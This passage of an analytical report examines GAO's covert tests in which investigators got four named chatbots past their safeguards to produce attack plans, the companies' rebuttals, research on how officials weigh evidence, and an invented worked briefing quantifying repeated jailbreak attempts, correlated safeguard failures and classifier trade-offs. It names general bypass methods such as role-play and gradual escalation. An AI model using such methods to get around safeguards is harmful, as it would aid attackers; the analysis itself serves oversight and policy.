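GAO did not measure whether the chatbots saved time, so "weeks or months" is an estimate. When Anthropic objected that the tests had no baseline, the auditors answered that a controlled comparison with web searches would be useful but that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of their work. The estimate is plausible because chatbots are good at finding and combining scattered information quickly. Tech Against Terrorism's comparison with web searches gives it some support, but that test graded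 single answers, not whole plans. To measure the difference, GAO could have given a second team the same scenario and 12 hours with a search engine.

Even if a chatbot saved someone a lot of planning time, the other obstacles would remain. Walsh told Cybernews that a chatbot can't go to the store for you. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) argues that GAO exposed one weak defence, and that how much this matters depends on the defences behind it, most of which are unfinished.

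The summary page also omits how often the platforms refused. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) describes a video, released by GAO with the report, in which Walsh gave a partial answer. One company had told GAO that, of more than 300 prompts, a third got harmless answers, a third were refused and a third were redirected to something less harmful. Walsh replied that the investigators had still got what they wanted.

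That company was probably OpenAI, which reviewed 325 responses and said that three, less than 1 percent, fell short of its policies. A legislator could hear "yes, it provided a plan" from the auditors and "under 1 percent" from the company about the same conversations. Both could be right, because an attacker needs only a few bad answers and can fill in the rest of a plan from answers that look harmless individually. OpenAI's figure is a fair measure of how often the company judged that its model broke its rules, but a poor measure of what a persistent user can obtain.

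Four successes in four tests also do not establish how often such an effort works. If it worked only half the time, all four tests would still succeed one time in 16. GAO's one success on each platform was enough to show that the platform's safeguards could fail.

### The companies' letters

The companies' comments take up 14 pages near the end of the report, but on the summary page GAO condenses them to one sentence, that officials generally said they would continue to improve safety. A member who reads only that page will not learn that the companies disputed anything.

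Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. But it said it could not verify the findings and asked for more detail so that it could reproduce them, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. That request seems reasonable, since GAO's reason for hiding its prompts from the public hardly applies to a developer trying to fix the weakness. Anthropic also objected to comparing platforms tested with different scenarios.

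GAO conceded much of this, agreeing, according to MeriTalk, that the tests captured one point in time, involved too few trials for statistical significance and did not support comparing platforms. In a June phone call, Anthropic had made a similar argument about uplift, with its best model at stake, and an administration official had dismissed the comparison with other models. The GAO auditors, who did not have to decide whether to shut down a model, accepted that the missing comparison would be useful but kept their conclusion.

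OpenAI's main complaint was that GAO had not consistently separated ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators and outside sources. GAO referred OpenAI to the methodology and replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information someone could use in an attack. That reply supports the "yes" in the table but doesn't establish how much of the plan came from ChatGPT.

All four companies said their products had improved since the spring, and GAO did not test newer versions. Homeland Security Newswire lists the models tested as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. By November, Anthropic had released Fable 5 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI gave Astra the investigators' old requests and reported more refusals and safer alternatives. It said Astra refused the prompts that had produced the three bad responses. Nobody outside the company has verified this.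 The test was also easier than the original because OpenAI reused recorded prompts instead of rewording them after a refusal, as a live attacker would.

FAR.AI's July tests provide some independent evidence that newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI resist well-known techniques better. But in those tests FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks, which someone planning a single attack doesn't need.

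Google pointed to its policy against dangerous uses and said it expected users to follow it. The policy gives Google grounds to close an account, but it will not deter someone who is planning a bombing. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, gave a more informative answer. It said that its moderation differs by type of account, and that the paid American accounts GAO used pose less risk than free or foreign ones. This is a sensible way to spare most customers needless refusals, but an attacker in the United States might get more lenient treatment by buying a subscription.

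### The explainer of December 2025

Ten months before it finished the report, GAO told Congress in a two-page explainer, *Malicious Use of Generative AI* (2025), that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse. The reason it gives is that these systems can't easily distinguish harmless requests from malicious ones. It also describes some methods of misuse, such as asking a model to play a character or moving towards a forbidden subject in small, innocent-looking steps.

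A legislator who had read the explainer should not have been surprised by the covert tests, and would also have known that safeguards need continuous development and a lot of money, and that developers' incentives favour performance over security. Those points are more useful for writing a law than a table of "yes" results. But the explainer, which GAO labelled "not an audit product", names no product, and its best example is a claim by unnamed researchers that they had broken a new system within a day of its release. The later report adds evidence from GAO's own tests of chatbots that legislators and their voters already use.

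The test record supports only the claim that nobody has yet fully secured an AI system. GAO overstates this in its explainer when it writes that the standards institute NIST and others have found that no AI system "can be fully secured".

### Headlines, and what Hassan asked for

Mascaro's (2026) headline for the Associated Press, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, mentioned the investigators. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) said the platforms planned an attack "when asked to", which suggests that they never refused, although the article explains that they did. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok fail US safety tests* (2026) described the audit as a test the chatbots failed, but GAO had set no pass mark.

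Hassan summed up the report by saying that a terrorist could log on and "in less than 12 hours walk away with a concrete playbook". She didn't mention that the investigators had bypassed the chatbots' safeguards or that they had contributed to the results themselves. She also said that the threat was "no longer theoretical" and that a major AI-assisted attack would happen eventually unless Congress acted. GAO's tests were simulations, so they can't support that forecast. Tech Against Terrorism's count of real plots in which attackers used AI is better evidence that the threat is no longer theoretical.

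Hassan will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee in the new Congress, and she promised that one of its first hearings would deal with AI risks. Republicans have shown interest too. Representative August Pfluger wrote in his own request to GAO in March that the challenges of countering such threats "are not well understood", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmaker calls for GAO review of threat actors weaponizing AI* (2026).

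GAO made no recommendations because, Walsh explained, it normally advises government agencies and these were private products. Hassan herself called for legislation, stronger safeguards before a model's release, regular updates and the reporting of illegal activity to the police. All four platforms already had some safeguards, so a law on testing before release would have to specify which attacks a model must withstand. The common techniques that GAO used would be an obvious minimum.

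Requiring companies to report conversations to the police could help in a case like that of the suspended account, where the safeguards failed but the company may have noticed something afterwards. Companies would still have to decide which conversations to report, and many alarming ones come from novelists, researchers and people who are just curious. If the rule had applied in the spring of 2026, for example, a company might well have reported GAO's investigators.

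## What experiments show about how officials take in evidence

Senator Hassan left the auditors' caveats out of her summary, and Secretary Lutnick left CAISI's figures out of his. People usually blame such omissions on the officials' ignorance, lack of time, habit of believing what suits them, fear of being blamed for a visible failure, or distrust of the speaker. The cases so far can't show which explanation is right, because several often applied at once. Experiments can separate some of them by giving similar officials the same facts in different forms. Researchers have done this with Danish councillors, American civil servants and Brazilian mayors, among others, though on subjects such as schools and tax letters rather than AI.

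### Facts that contradict a politician's views

In November 2014 researchers emailed all 2,445 city councillors in Denmark, and 954 (39 percent) took part in a survey. Some saw invented figures on parents' satisfaction with two schools and were asked which school did better. They had to compare proportions to find the one right answer. If 126 of 150 parents are satisfied with one school and 225 of 300 with another, for example, the second has more satisfied parents but the first has the higher rate, 84 percent compared with 75.

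Other councillors answered the same kind of question about road maintenance. When the suppliers were named only A and B, 73 to 77 percent of councillors chose correctly. For the remaining groups, the researchers labelled one supplier public and the other private. Danish councils constantly argue about whether private firms should deliver public services, and the researchers had asked participants for their views earlier in the survey. An estimated 84 to 98 percent of the councillors whose views the figures supported most answered correctly, compared with only 38 to 61 percent of those whose views the figures contradicted most. Guessing would have scored 50 percent. The bias was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons.

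In another experiment, on rehabilitation after injuries, the researchers expected more evidence to reduce the bias. Councillors saw one, three or five sets of figures that all favoured the same provider. When the private provider did better, the gap in correct answers between its strongest supporters and its strongest opponents grew from 28 percentage points with one set of figures to 50 with five. The supporters answered correctly more often, while the opponents hardly changed. The gap grew by a similar amount when the public provider did better, but that result was not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that extra figures do not reduce the bias than that they increase it.

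The researchers asked only what the table showed. A councillor whose years of experience had taught her to doubt private schools could reasonably keep that view despite one table, but her experience would not justify misreading the table. The researchers also surveyed 1,006 ordinary Danes and found no significant difference in bias between them and the politicians.

Christensen and Moynihan (2024) found in *Motivated reasoning and policy information* that politicians who had to justify their evaluations relied more on their existing attitudes and less on the information. They were also more resistant than the general public to attempts to reduce this bias. An official who has to write a memo defending her reading of a jailbreak report may get better at defending it without reconsidering it.

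The Danish result applies most directly to comparisons such as the one between DeepSeek and its American rivals, where many readers already have a favourite. Testers could label the models "Model A" and "Model B" and reveal their names only after officials have said what the scores mean. The result is less relevant to the June dispute over Fable 5, which was about what to measure, because a person can prefer one measure to another without misreading either.

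### How strongly officials respond to size and uncertainty

An official can read a table correctly and still give it too much or too little weight. Vivalt and Coville measured this in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023) with 400 people, mostly recruited at workshops and headquarters of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, mainly government programme officers and mid-level ministry staff. The rest were researchers or practitioners who ran aid programmes.

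Participants estimated how much a programme, such as payments to poor families on certain conditions, would raise school enrolment. They did this by spreading probability over a range of possible effects. They then saw new results and made a second estimate. Vivalt and Coville compared the change with a standard rule of statistics:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study's result − old estimate)

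The weight k is the variance of the old belief divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the study's result. Suppose an official expects a rise of 2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1, and a study finds a rise of 5. If the study's standard deviation is also 1, k is 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.5, and she should expect 3.5 points. If the study is less precise, with a standard deviation of 3, k is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1, and she should expect only 2.3.

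Someone who ignored the study's margin of error would make the same adjustment both times. The participants seemed to lean this way, but only one of the three main tests was statistically significant. The evidence was better that they gave more weight to good news (a result above their own estimate) than to bad news. In a simulation with both biases, a typical participant who had seen six studies would expect a programme to work about 9 percent better than she should, and her range of plausible effects would be 31 percent too narrow.

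The bias towards good news is a poor guide to how officials will react to a jailbreak. If it carried over to AI, officials would be too quick to believe that safeguards work, but in June they did the opposite. People who work on aid programmes presumably want them to succeed, while a security official may have no such hope for a company's product.

Participants did take uncertainty into account when allocating money. Vivalt and Coville asked 308 of them to divide funds between cash payments, school meals and further research, and promised to carry out one person's choice. Participants who saw wide margins of error for the cash payments allocated 8.4 percentage points less to those payments and 5.7 points more to research. Officials may therefore underestimate how uncertain a result is but still prefer to fund more research when given the option.

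The form of the information mattered too. In a separate experiment with 877 online workers, participants paid more for a result with a 99 percent confidence interval than for one with a 95 percent interval, although both contained the same information. They responded more sensibly to sample sizes. The participants were not officials, but the result suggests that a tester who reports "50 requests, 50 successes" should keep both numbers when shortening the sentence.

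In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell (2022) studied how much officials care about the size of an effect. The 192 participants, employees of 22 US federal agencies, each read descriptions of six invented programmes and stated the most their department should pay for each. The descriptions varied in how many people the programme reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether it changed the outcome that mattered or only a step towards it.

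The employees' valuations had an elasticity of 0.33 with respect to impact, so they valued a programme with ten times the impact only about twice as much. Valuations proportional to impact would have an elasticity of 1. *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*, a summary from the Office of Evaluation Sciences, the government office that worked on the experiment, reports that valuations rise by 33 percent when impact rises by 100 percent. An elasticity of 0.33 actually implies a rise of about 26 percent, which is also far less than proportional.

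Officials' preferences may explain some of this, since launching a programme can help a career whatever the programme's size, but they can't explain all of it, because two simple aids changed the answers. When employees saw two similar programmes side by side, the elasticity rose by 0.26, which meant they valued ten times the impact almost four times as much. When they saw each programme's annual cost per person helped, the elasticity rose by 0.20, although that figure was calculated only from numbers they already had.

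A briefer could easily copy the first of these aids by printing a jailbroken model's answer next to one from a weaker model or a search engine. In the June calls, officials heard such a comparison only by phone.

The second aid would be harder to copy. Toma and Bell had invented the programmes, so they could calculate the impact of each in years of benefit to people. Nobody can calculate the harm from a jailbreak that reliably, and a precise figure could lead officials to mistake a guess for a measurement.

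### Mayors who acted on research

The largest of these projects, *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), covered 2,150 Brazilian municipalities and had the most encouraging result. In the first experiment, summarised by Columbia Business School, 900 officials from 657 municipalities could pay to learn how well a programme for young children had worked. They were willing to pay about $36 on average and tended to change their beliefs when they heard the results.

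The mayors valued large studies more than small ones but did not distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries. They may have had good reason not to, since some programmes work much the same way everywhere. But with AI tests, it often matters a lot which model a result comes from, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may fail on another's.

The second experiment tested whether information changed what mayors did. At a national convention, researchers invited some mayors to a session about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. Attendees heard a presentation and took home a short printed brief. After 15 to 24 months, the information had raised the probability that a municipality was sending such letters by 10 percentage points. Columbia Business School describes this as a 33 percent increase, which implies a rise from about 30 to 40 percent.

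That is a large effect for one meeting and a leaflet, although about nine in ten of the informed mayors did what they would have done anyway. The subject was also unusually easy, because reminder letters are cheap, few voters feel strongly about them, and a convinced mayor knows exactly what to do next. A minister who is told only that some jailbreaks will always get through has no comparable next step. The Brazilian result suggests that the briefer should include one, such as ordering a test or limiting access for a few days, but Hjort and colleagues did not compare briefings with and without a recommended action.

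### Stating uncertainty in numbers and in words

Experts sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) describes four experiments and a field trial on the BBC News website that tested whether this happens. Readers saw short news texts about subjects such as immigration and climate change. Some versions gave only a figure, some added a numerical range, and some said in words that the figure was uncertain.

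Readers noticed the uncertainty, but a numerical range reduced their trust only slightly, while vague words reduced it more. Readers' existing views affected how far they trusted the figures, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a later experiment with 10,519 people, in which a range around a Covid-19 statistic slightly lowered trust in the number and had no effect on trust in its source.

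Older research is less reassuring. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites studies of environmental health risks in which 25 to 49 percent of participants saw a range as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8 to 20 percent saw it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. In one early study, about a third thought the range made the government seem less competent. A briefer should expect a few listeners to react badly even if the average effect is small.

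These participants were members of the public, and in the two recent projects they read about public statistics. A company that gives a range for its own product's failure rate could gain or lose more from such candour. The safest conclusion is that a government tester risks little by writing "between 5 and 12 percent" instead of "about 8 percent".

Readers also attach the wrong numbers to words for probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses fixed terms such as "very likely", which means a probability of over 90 percent. Budescu, Broomell and Por showed in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty* that American readers misunderstood these terms. Budescu, Por and colleagues then repeated the work with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. They reported in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements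 around the world* (2014) that laypeople's interpretations were too close to 50 percent.

According to Fordham University, most readers of one sentence took "very likely" to mean around 70 percent, when the panel meant over 90 percent. Those readers thought the panel had about a 30 percent chance of being wrong, at least three times what it meant. Giving readers a table of definitions helped less than putting the number in the sentence, as in "very likely (over 90 percent)". For the most extreme terms, adding the number doubled the share of readers who understood them as the panel intended.

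Suppose an engineer tells a minister that a jailbreak is "very unlikely" to help a beginner, meaning a probability under 10 percent. If the minister makes the same kind of error, she may take this to mean about 30 percent and reasonably decide to act. Officials who regularly read intelligence assessments may do better than the public did. But "narrow", "robust" and "serious", the words people used about Fable 5, have no agreed probabilities. An engineer who has no number can at least say what the testers tried and for how long.

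### The appeal of removing a risk completely

Even an official who understands the numbers may prefer a smaller overall reduction in risk if it eliminates one danger. Psychologists call this zero-risk bias. In 1993 Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther reported a survey on hazardous waste cleanup that they had mailed to legislators, judges, and oil and chemical executives, among others. One question described two sites, one causing eight cancer cases a year and the other four.

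Respondents ranked three plans for cleaning up two sites, with eight cases of cancer a year at the larger site and four at the smaller. Two of the plans prevented six cases a year. The third prevented only five, including all four at the smaller site, yet 42 percent of respondents ranked it above at least one of the others.

Most respondents did not make this mistake, so we can't assume that every official will. The preference can also be sensible in practice, because a town with a completely clean site can stop testing its water, and its mayor can truthfully tell residents that the danger is over.

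With jailbreaks, the bias would favor eliminating the one that made the news. Suppose criminals misuse a model 12 times a month, four times with a famous jailbreak and eight times with others. The developer can afford either to block the famous one completely or to add monitoring that would prevent six of the 12 cases. Monitoring is the better choice, but "we have fixed the jailbreak" is much easier to announce than "we have halved misuse". Officials who reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass may have been thinking this way. But nobody offered them a choice between two partial reductions, so their demand does not show that they had the bias.

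Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2009) argue in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* that people who can easily call an event to mind may take excessive precautions against it, while people who can't may do nothing. The vivid April demonstration to members of Congress could therefore have corrected real neglect of the risk or caused an overreaction.

### What a campaign learned from briefing British lawmakers

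Some of the most detailed evidence about briefings on AI comes from ControlAI, a campaign group. It wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because it believes such systems could cause human extinction. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, one of the group's policy advisers, describes meetings with more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were members of the House of Commons, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the others came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

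The group asked each of them to support a public statement. An update, ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, counts 140 first briefings, 126 with parliamentarians and 14 with staff alone. ControlAI has since reported briefing more than 150 parliamentarians and having more than 100 supporters of the campaign.

These numbers show that a small organisation can get lawmakers to listen to an alarming and fairly abstract message about AI, but not how much the briefings persuaded anyone. Lawmakers who already worried about AI may have been more willing to accept a meeting, and ControlAI had no comparison group that heard a different message or none. A forum analysis, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, compares the group's recruitment rate with those of other campaigns and considers their staffing and advantages at launch. The comparison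 is a useful check on the group's own account, though it can't establish what the same lawmakers would have done without a briefing.

ControlAI treats a lawmaker's public stance as a verifiable signal that the lawmaker understands the problem. A signature verifies the stance, but someone can sign after a persuasive half hour and be unable to explain the argument the next day. A campaign can accept this because it mainly needs the signature. A tester explaining a jailbreak needs the official to remember the conditions, and the number of supporters is weak evidence that an official will.

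The campaign's message is also easier to convey because it covers one danger and one requested action. Someone briefing officials on a jailbreak may have to explain that the bypass is real, that it adds little to what criminals can already do, and that a later one might add more.

The campaign has gained a little support in Parliament. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill drafted by ControlAI. It was a private member's bill, a kind that very rarely becomes law. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, Ahmed (2026) reported in July that Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, was leading the effort with the group.

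### How well the usual explanations hold up

Part of the difficulty is that officials don't know how to use the facts they have. When Toma and Bell gave senior federal employees a list of ten barriers to using evidence, they most often chose uncertainty about how to turn evidence into action and difficulty interpreting what it implied. Employees with more experience of such decisions responded more to a programme's impact, which also suggests that skill matters.

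More expertise may not remove every error. The policymakers in Vivalt and Coville's study knew less about the programmes than the researchers did and were more certain of their estimates, yet the two groups showed similar biases. With only about 84 policymakers in the sample, the study could have missed a moderate difference. A technical lecture would probably help officials less than a good comparison and a clear statement of the options.

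Lack of time is a plausible explanation but has less support. The employees chose it from Toma and Bell's list less often than the two difficulties with interpretation. But they were describing ordinary work on government programmes, and people are not always good judges of what holds them back. None of these experiments tested officials who had to decide within 90 minutes while a company argued with them on the phone, and time pressure could easily matter more in that situation.

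The evidence is strongest for motivated reasoning, the habit of fitting evidence to what one already believes. The Danish experiments found a large effect in a large sample of real politicians, and Christensen and Moynihan also found the habit in politicians. It probably carries over to AI where officials have strong feelings about China, regulation or a particular company. The extent is unknown, because a councillor who misreads a percentage has made a plain error, while two people can honestly disagree about how much a jailbreak matters. The Danish citizens' answers suggest that developers' staff may read test results about their own model just as selectively.

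Officials may ignore caveats they fully understand because they fear being blamed for visible failures. If a minister leaves a model online and someone uses it in an attack, everyone will know whom to blame. If she shuts it down unnecessarily, many users lose out, but most of them will never learn what the model would have done for them. Christensen and Moynihan's experiment does not test this explanation, since having to explain an evaluation is different from fearing a scandal. Researchers could test it by giving officials the same jailbreak report and telling only half of them that the press would learn of their decision.

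Officials who dismiss what a company tells them may be reasoning well, although the last explanation, distrust of the speaker, assumes they are making a mistake. Suppose that of 200 reported bypasses, 100 are minor and 100 are serious. The developer calls 95 of the minor ones minor, but it also calls 80 of the serious ones minor because it wants to keep selling its product. It has then called 175 bypasses minor, and 95 of them are. An official who hears the developer call a bypass minor should therefore raise her confidence that it is minor from 50 percent to only 54.

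Now suppose an independent tester calls 90 of the minor bypasses minor, but only 10 of the serious ones. When this tester says "minor", the official's confidence that the bypass is minor should rise from 50 percent to 90. She is right to give the word more weight when it comes from the tester than when it comes from the company. The numbers are invented, but they show why a company can be completely truthful and still fail to persuade a careful listener.

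By the same logic, she should take a company more seriously when it speaks against its own interest. Officials could therefore believe Anthropic's warnings about Mythos and doubt its reassurance about the bypass without contradicting themselves. But even a warning deserves some doubt, because a frightening description can also advertise a product's power.

This defence of the officials does not extend to treating the developer's word as a reason to conclude that the bypass is serious, as someone who disliked the company might. In the example, the developer's word still moves the official slightly towards "minor".

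## Stating the risk that remains: a worked briefing

Even when officials discount a developer's reassurances, the developer can still give them facts that their own testers can check. In this example, a company called Larkfield wants to release Heron, a model good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. The minister responsible can allow the release, restrict it or forbid it. Larkfield, Heron and all the numbers about them are invented.

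| Heron (invented) | Figure (invented) |
|---|---|
| Expected requests a day | 10 million, of which 100 are malicious |
| Safeguards against jailbreaks | Three, each of which misses 10 percent of attacks |
| Attacks that get past all three and produce a usable answer | One in ten |
| Classifier's record on ordinary traffic | Catches 99 percent of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless ones |
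| Limit on accounts | Larkfield closes an account after 50 blocked requests |
| Working attack code for 40 known software flaws | Heron with its safeguards bypassed: 12; best free model: 4 |

### Repeated attempts and shared blind spots

Larkfield's engineers tell the minister's staff that one attempt in 10,000 gets a usable answer out of Heron. That sounds like almost never, but an attacker can keep trying. Each attempt fails with probability 0.9999. If the attempts are independent, the probability that 20,000 of them all fail is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 20,000 times, or about 0.14. The chance of at least one success is therefore

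1 − (1 − 0.0001)^20,000 ≈ 0.86, or 86 percent.

The attacker would need about 400 accounts, because Larkfield closes each one after 50 blocked requests. If 20,000 curious people each tried once, the chance that at least one of them succeeded would also be 86 percent. The minister should worry less about that case, since whoever succeeds probably has no use for the answer.

Real attempts are not independent. Someone who keeps sending nearly the same wording will do worse than the formula predicts, while someone who studies each refusal and adjusts will do better.

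The figure of one in 10,000 also needs checking, because Larkfield calculated it instead of measuring it. The engineers tested the three safeguards separately and found that each missed 10 percent of attacks. They multiplied the three rates (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001) and concluded that 0.1 percent of attacks should get past all three. One in ten of those produces a usable answer, which gives one in 10,000.

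Multiplying is correct only if the safeguards fail independently. If all three miss the same attacks, 10 percent get through, as if Larkfield had a single safeguard. One attempt in 100 would then produce a usable answer, and an attacker would have roughly the same 86 percent chance of getting one after 200 attempts instead of 20,000.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, therefore argue that researchers should often prefer a method that fails in different circumstances from the others, even if it is less reliable than one that fails in the same circumstances. The same arithmetic applies to filters against jailbreaks, although their paper is about making AI systems behave safely in general.

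Safeguards can share a weakness without anyone intending it. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes a bomb with four safety mechanisms that fell from an aircraft. The fall disengaged one, and two more became useless when the aircraft broke up. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a preprint by Nogueira and colleagues, who compared programs that twelve AI models had written for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Letting five programs vote gave less than half of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed.

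Writing programs is a different task from spotting dangerous requests, so we can't tell from these results how strongly a chatbot's safeguards are correlated. But developers have some reason to expect correlation when they build a classifier from a model closely related to the one it protects, as Anthropic has done. Developers can also reduce the correlation. Cunningham and colleagues found that a check on the model's internal calculations seemed to pick up different signals than a separate classifier did, and that the two worked better together than either did alone.

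Heron's safeguards lie between the extremes. Suppose 2 percent of attacks get past all three because they use a dialect that was missing from all the training data, and that the safeguards fail independently on everything else. Each safeguard still misses 10 percent of attacks overall, so Larkfield's separate tests give the same results as before. But about 2.05 percent of attacks now get past all three, some 20 times as many as Larkfield calculated, and nearly all of them use the dialect.

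Larkfield discovers this when it finally has outsiders test the whole system. They make 198,000 attempts. At one in 10,000, they should get about 20 usable answers, but they get about 400, or one in 500. At that rate, an attacker has an 86 percent chance of success after 1,000 attempts, which would take about 20 accounts.

### What caution costs

Larkfield could respond by making its classifier stricter. Few of the 100 malicious requests on an ordinary day are disguised, so the classifier catches 99 percent of them, a higher rate than against deliberate attacks. It misses one a day on average, leaving the other safeguards to deal with it. It also blocks 1 percent of the 9,999,900 harmless requests, or about 100,000 a day.

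So only about one in 1,000 blocked requests is malicious. If Larkfield's press office announced that the classifier had stopped 100,000 attacks in a day, it would be exaggerating about a thousandfold. If a law made the company report every blocked user to the police, nearly all the reports would concern innocent people.

Suppose a stricter setting catches 99.9 percent of malicious requests and blocks 5 percent of harmless ones. The classifier then misses one malicious request every ten days instead of one a day, but it blocks 500,000 harmless requests a day instead of 100,000. Larkfield's customers would have about 440,000 more harmless requests blocked for each additional malicious request stopped. That may be reasonable if the malicious request could help someone make a biological weapon, and excessive if it could only help someone deface a website.

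A blocked request inconveniences the customer less if another model answers it. Anthropic, for example, passes blocked Fable 5 requests to an older model. Better classifiers also reduce the inconvenience. At the refusal rate Cunningham and colleagues reported, a classifier would block about 5,000 of Heron's daily requests, although theirs screens only for help with weapons of mass destruction.

The 100 malicious requests are the least realistic number in this calculation, because a real developer can count only the malicious requests it recognises, not the ones it misses. It therefore has to estimate the catch rate from test examples. If customers send malicious requests that are harder to recognise than those examples, the classifier misses more than one a day and the developer may not notice.

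### A test without failures

None of the 198,000 attempts on Heron produced a universal jailbreak. Larkfield wants to tell the minister this, and Cunningham and colleagues reported the same result for Anthropic's classifiers after the same number of attempts.

Statisticians have a shortcut for such results, called the rule of three. If the true success rate is p, the probability of no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean test makes this probability 5 percent. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 198,000 attempts, p is about 3/198,000, so Larkfield could claim, with 95 percent confidence, that at most about one attempt in 66,000 finds a universal jailbreak.

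This is less comforting than it sounds, even if every assumption holds. At a rate of 1 in 66,000, an attacker who made another 198,000 attempts would have a 95 percent chance of finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's testers worked for a little over 1,700 hours, and the same rule applied to hours gives at most about one universal jailbreak per 570 hours, or 14 weeks of full-time work for one person. A minister would probably find that more alarming than 1 in 66,000.

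The result also depends on what counts as a failure. Anthropic's testers found one serious partial bypass. If that counts, there was one success in 198,000 attempts, and the upper limit rises to about 1 in 42,000.

The rule works well for a factory inspector who picks light bulbs at random, because the bulbs customers buy come from the same production line. Attackers do not pick their attempts at random from the ones testers have made. The bounty hunters' 569,000 failed attempts on the previous version of Anthropic's system give an upper limit of about 1 in 190,000 on the chance that an attempt succeeds, yet outside experts then broke it. The limit may have been right for the bounty hunters, but it did not apply to people with other skills and tools.

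Jailbreaks also differ from faulty bulbs because one success makes others more likely: someone who finds a jailbreak can reuse it immediately and post it online. For everyone who reads the post, the success rate becomes that of the technique, perhaps nine in ten, instead of 1 in 66,000. In briefing the minister, Larkfield should therefore state who tested Heron, for how long and with what tools, and leave out the upper limit.

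### How laws describe a risk above zero

The minister may ask whether she is allowed to accept a risk that Larkfield can't remove. Lawmakers in Europe and California have written AI rules that assume some risk will remain.

The EU's AI Act does so for the systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 9*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, a provider must reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible", add controls for those it can't eliminate, and ensure that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable". The sentence doesn't specify who judges, but in practice the provider does so first, since it runs the risk management process. Taken literally, "technically feasible" could require ever stricter classifiers, because Larkfield could always block more. But the same article calls for "an appropriate balance" in carrying out the measures.

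Article 9 also requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". This is useful because if Larkfield had promised before the test that at most one attempt in 1,000 would succeed, it could not decide afterwards that one in 500 was good enough.

A general-purpose model such as Heron would more likely come under a different part of the Act. Independent experts drafted a code of practice for that part in 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, calls the code voluntary and confirms that it is an adequate way to show compliance. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security.

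That chapter applies only to the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a developer to set and justify criteria for acceptable risk, and to add a safety margin that allows for, among other things, people getting around the safeguards. The developer may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as restricting or withdrawing the model, improving the safeguards and assessing the risk again.

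The safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the drafters give jailbreaking as an example. They set no number for "sufficiently", but the developer must send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make that explanation untrue. Larkfield might write that its explanation would no longer be true if someone published a jailbreaking technique that works every time.

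The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would instead have required developers of very expensive models to take "reasonable care" to avoid an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A court judging whether a developer had met this standard could have considered, among other things, whether its safety plan was worse than those of developers with comparable models. This would have left much of the judgement to a court after something had gone wrong, whereas the European code makes a developer set its criteria before release.

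The bill also dealt with uplift by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, not counting other models covered by the bill. A developer could have defended itself by pointing to a library or a small free model, but not to a rival's equally large model that gave the same answer. This would have prevented companies from excusing each new model by comparing it with the last one.

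The bill never became law. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller models became just as dangerous. He did not criticise the words "reasonable care" or "unreasonable risk", and he wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

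### Two briefings on the same facts

Larkfield could send the minister this:

> Heron has three layers of protection, which together stop 99.9 percent of attacks. Our classifier will block about 100,000 requests a day. In 198,000 attempts, testers found no universal jailbreak. A serious bypass remains possible, but we consider the risk low. We will keep you informed.

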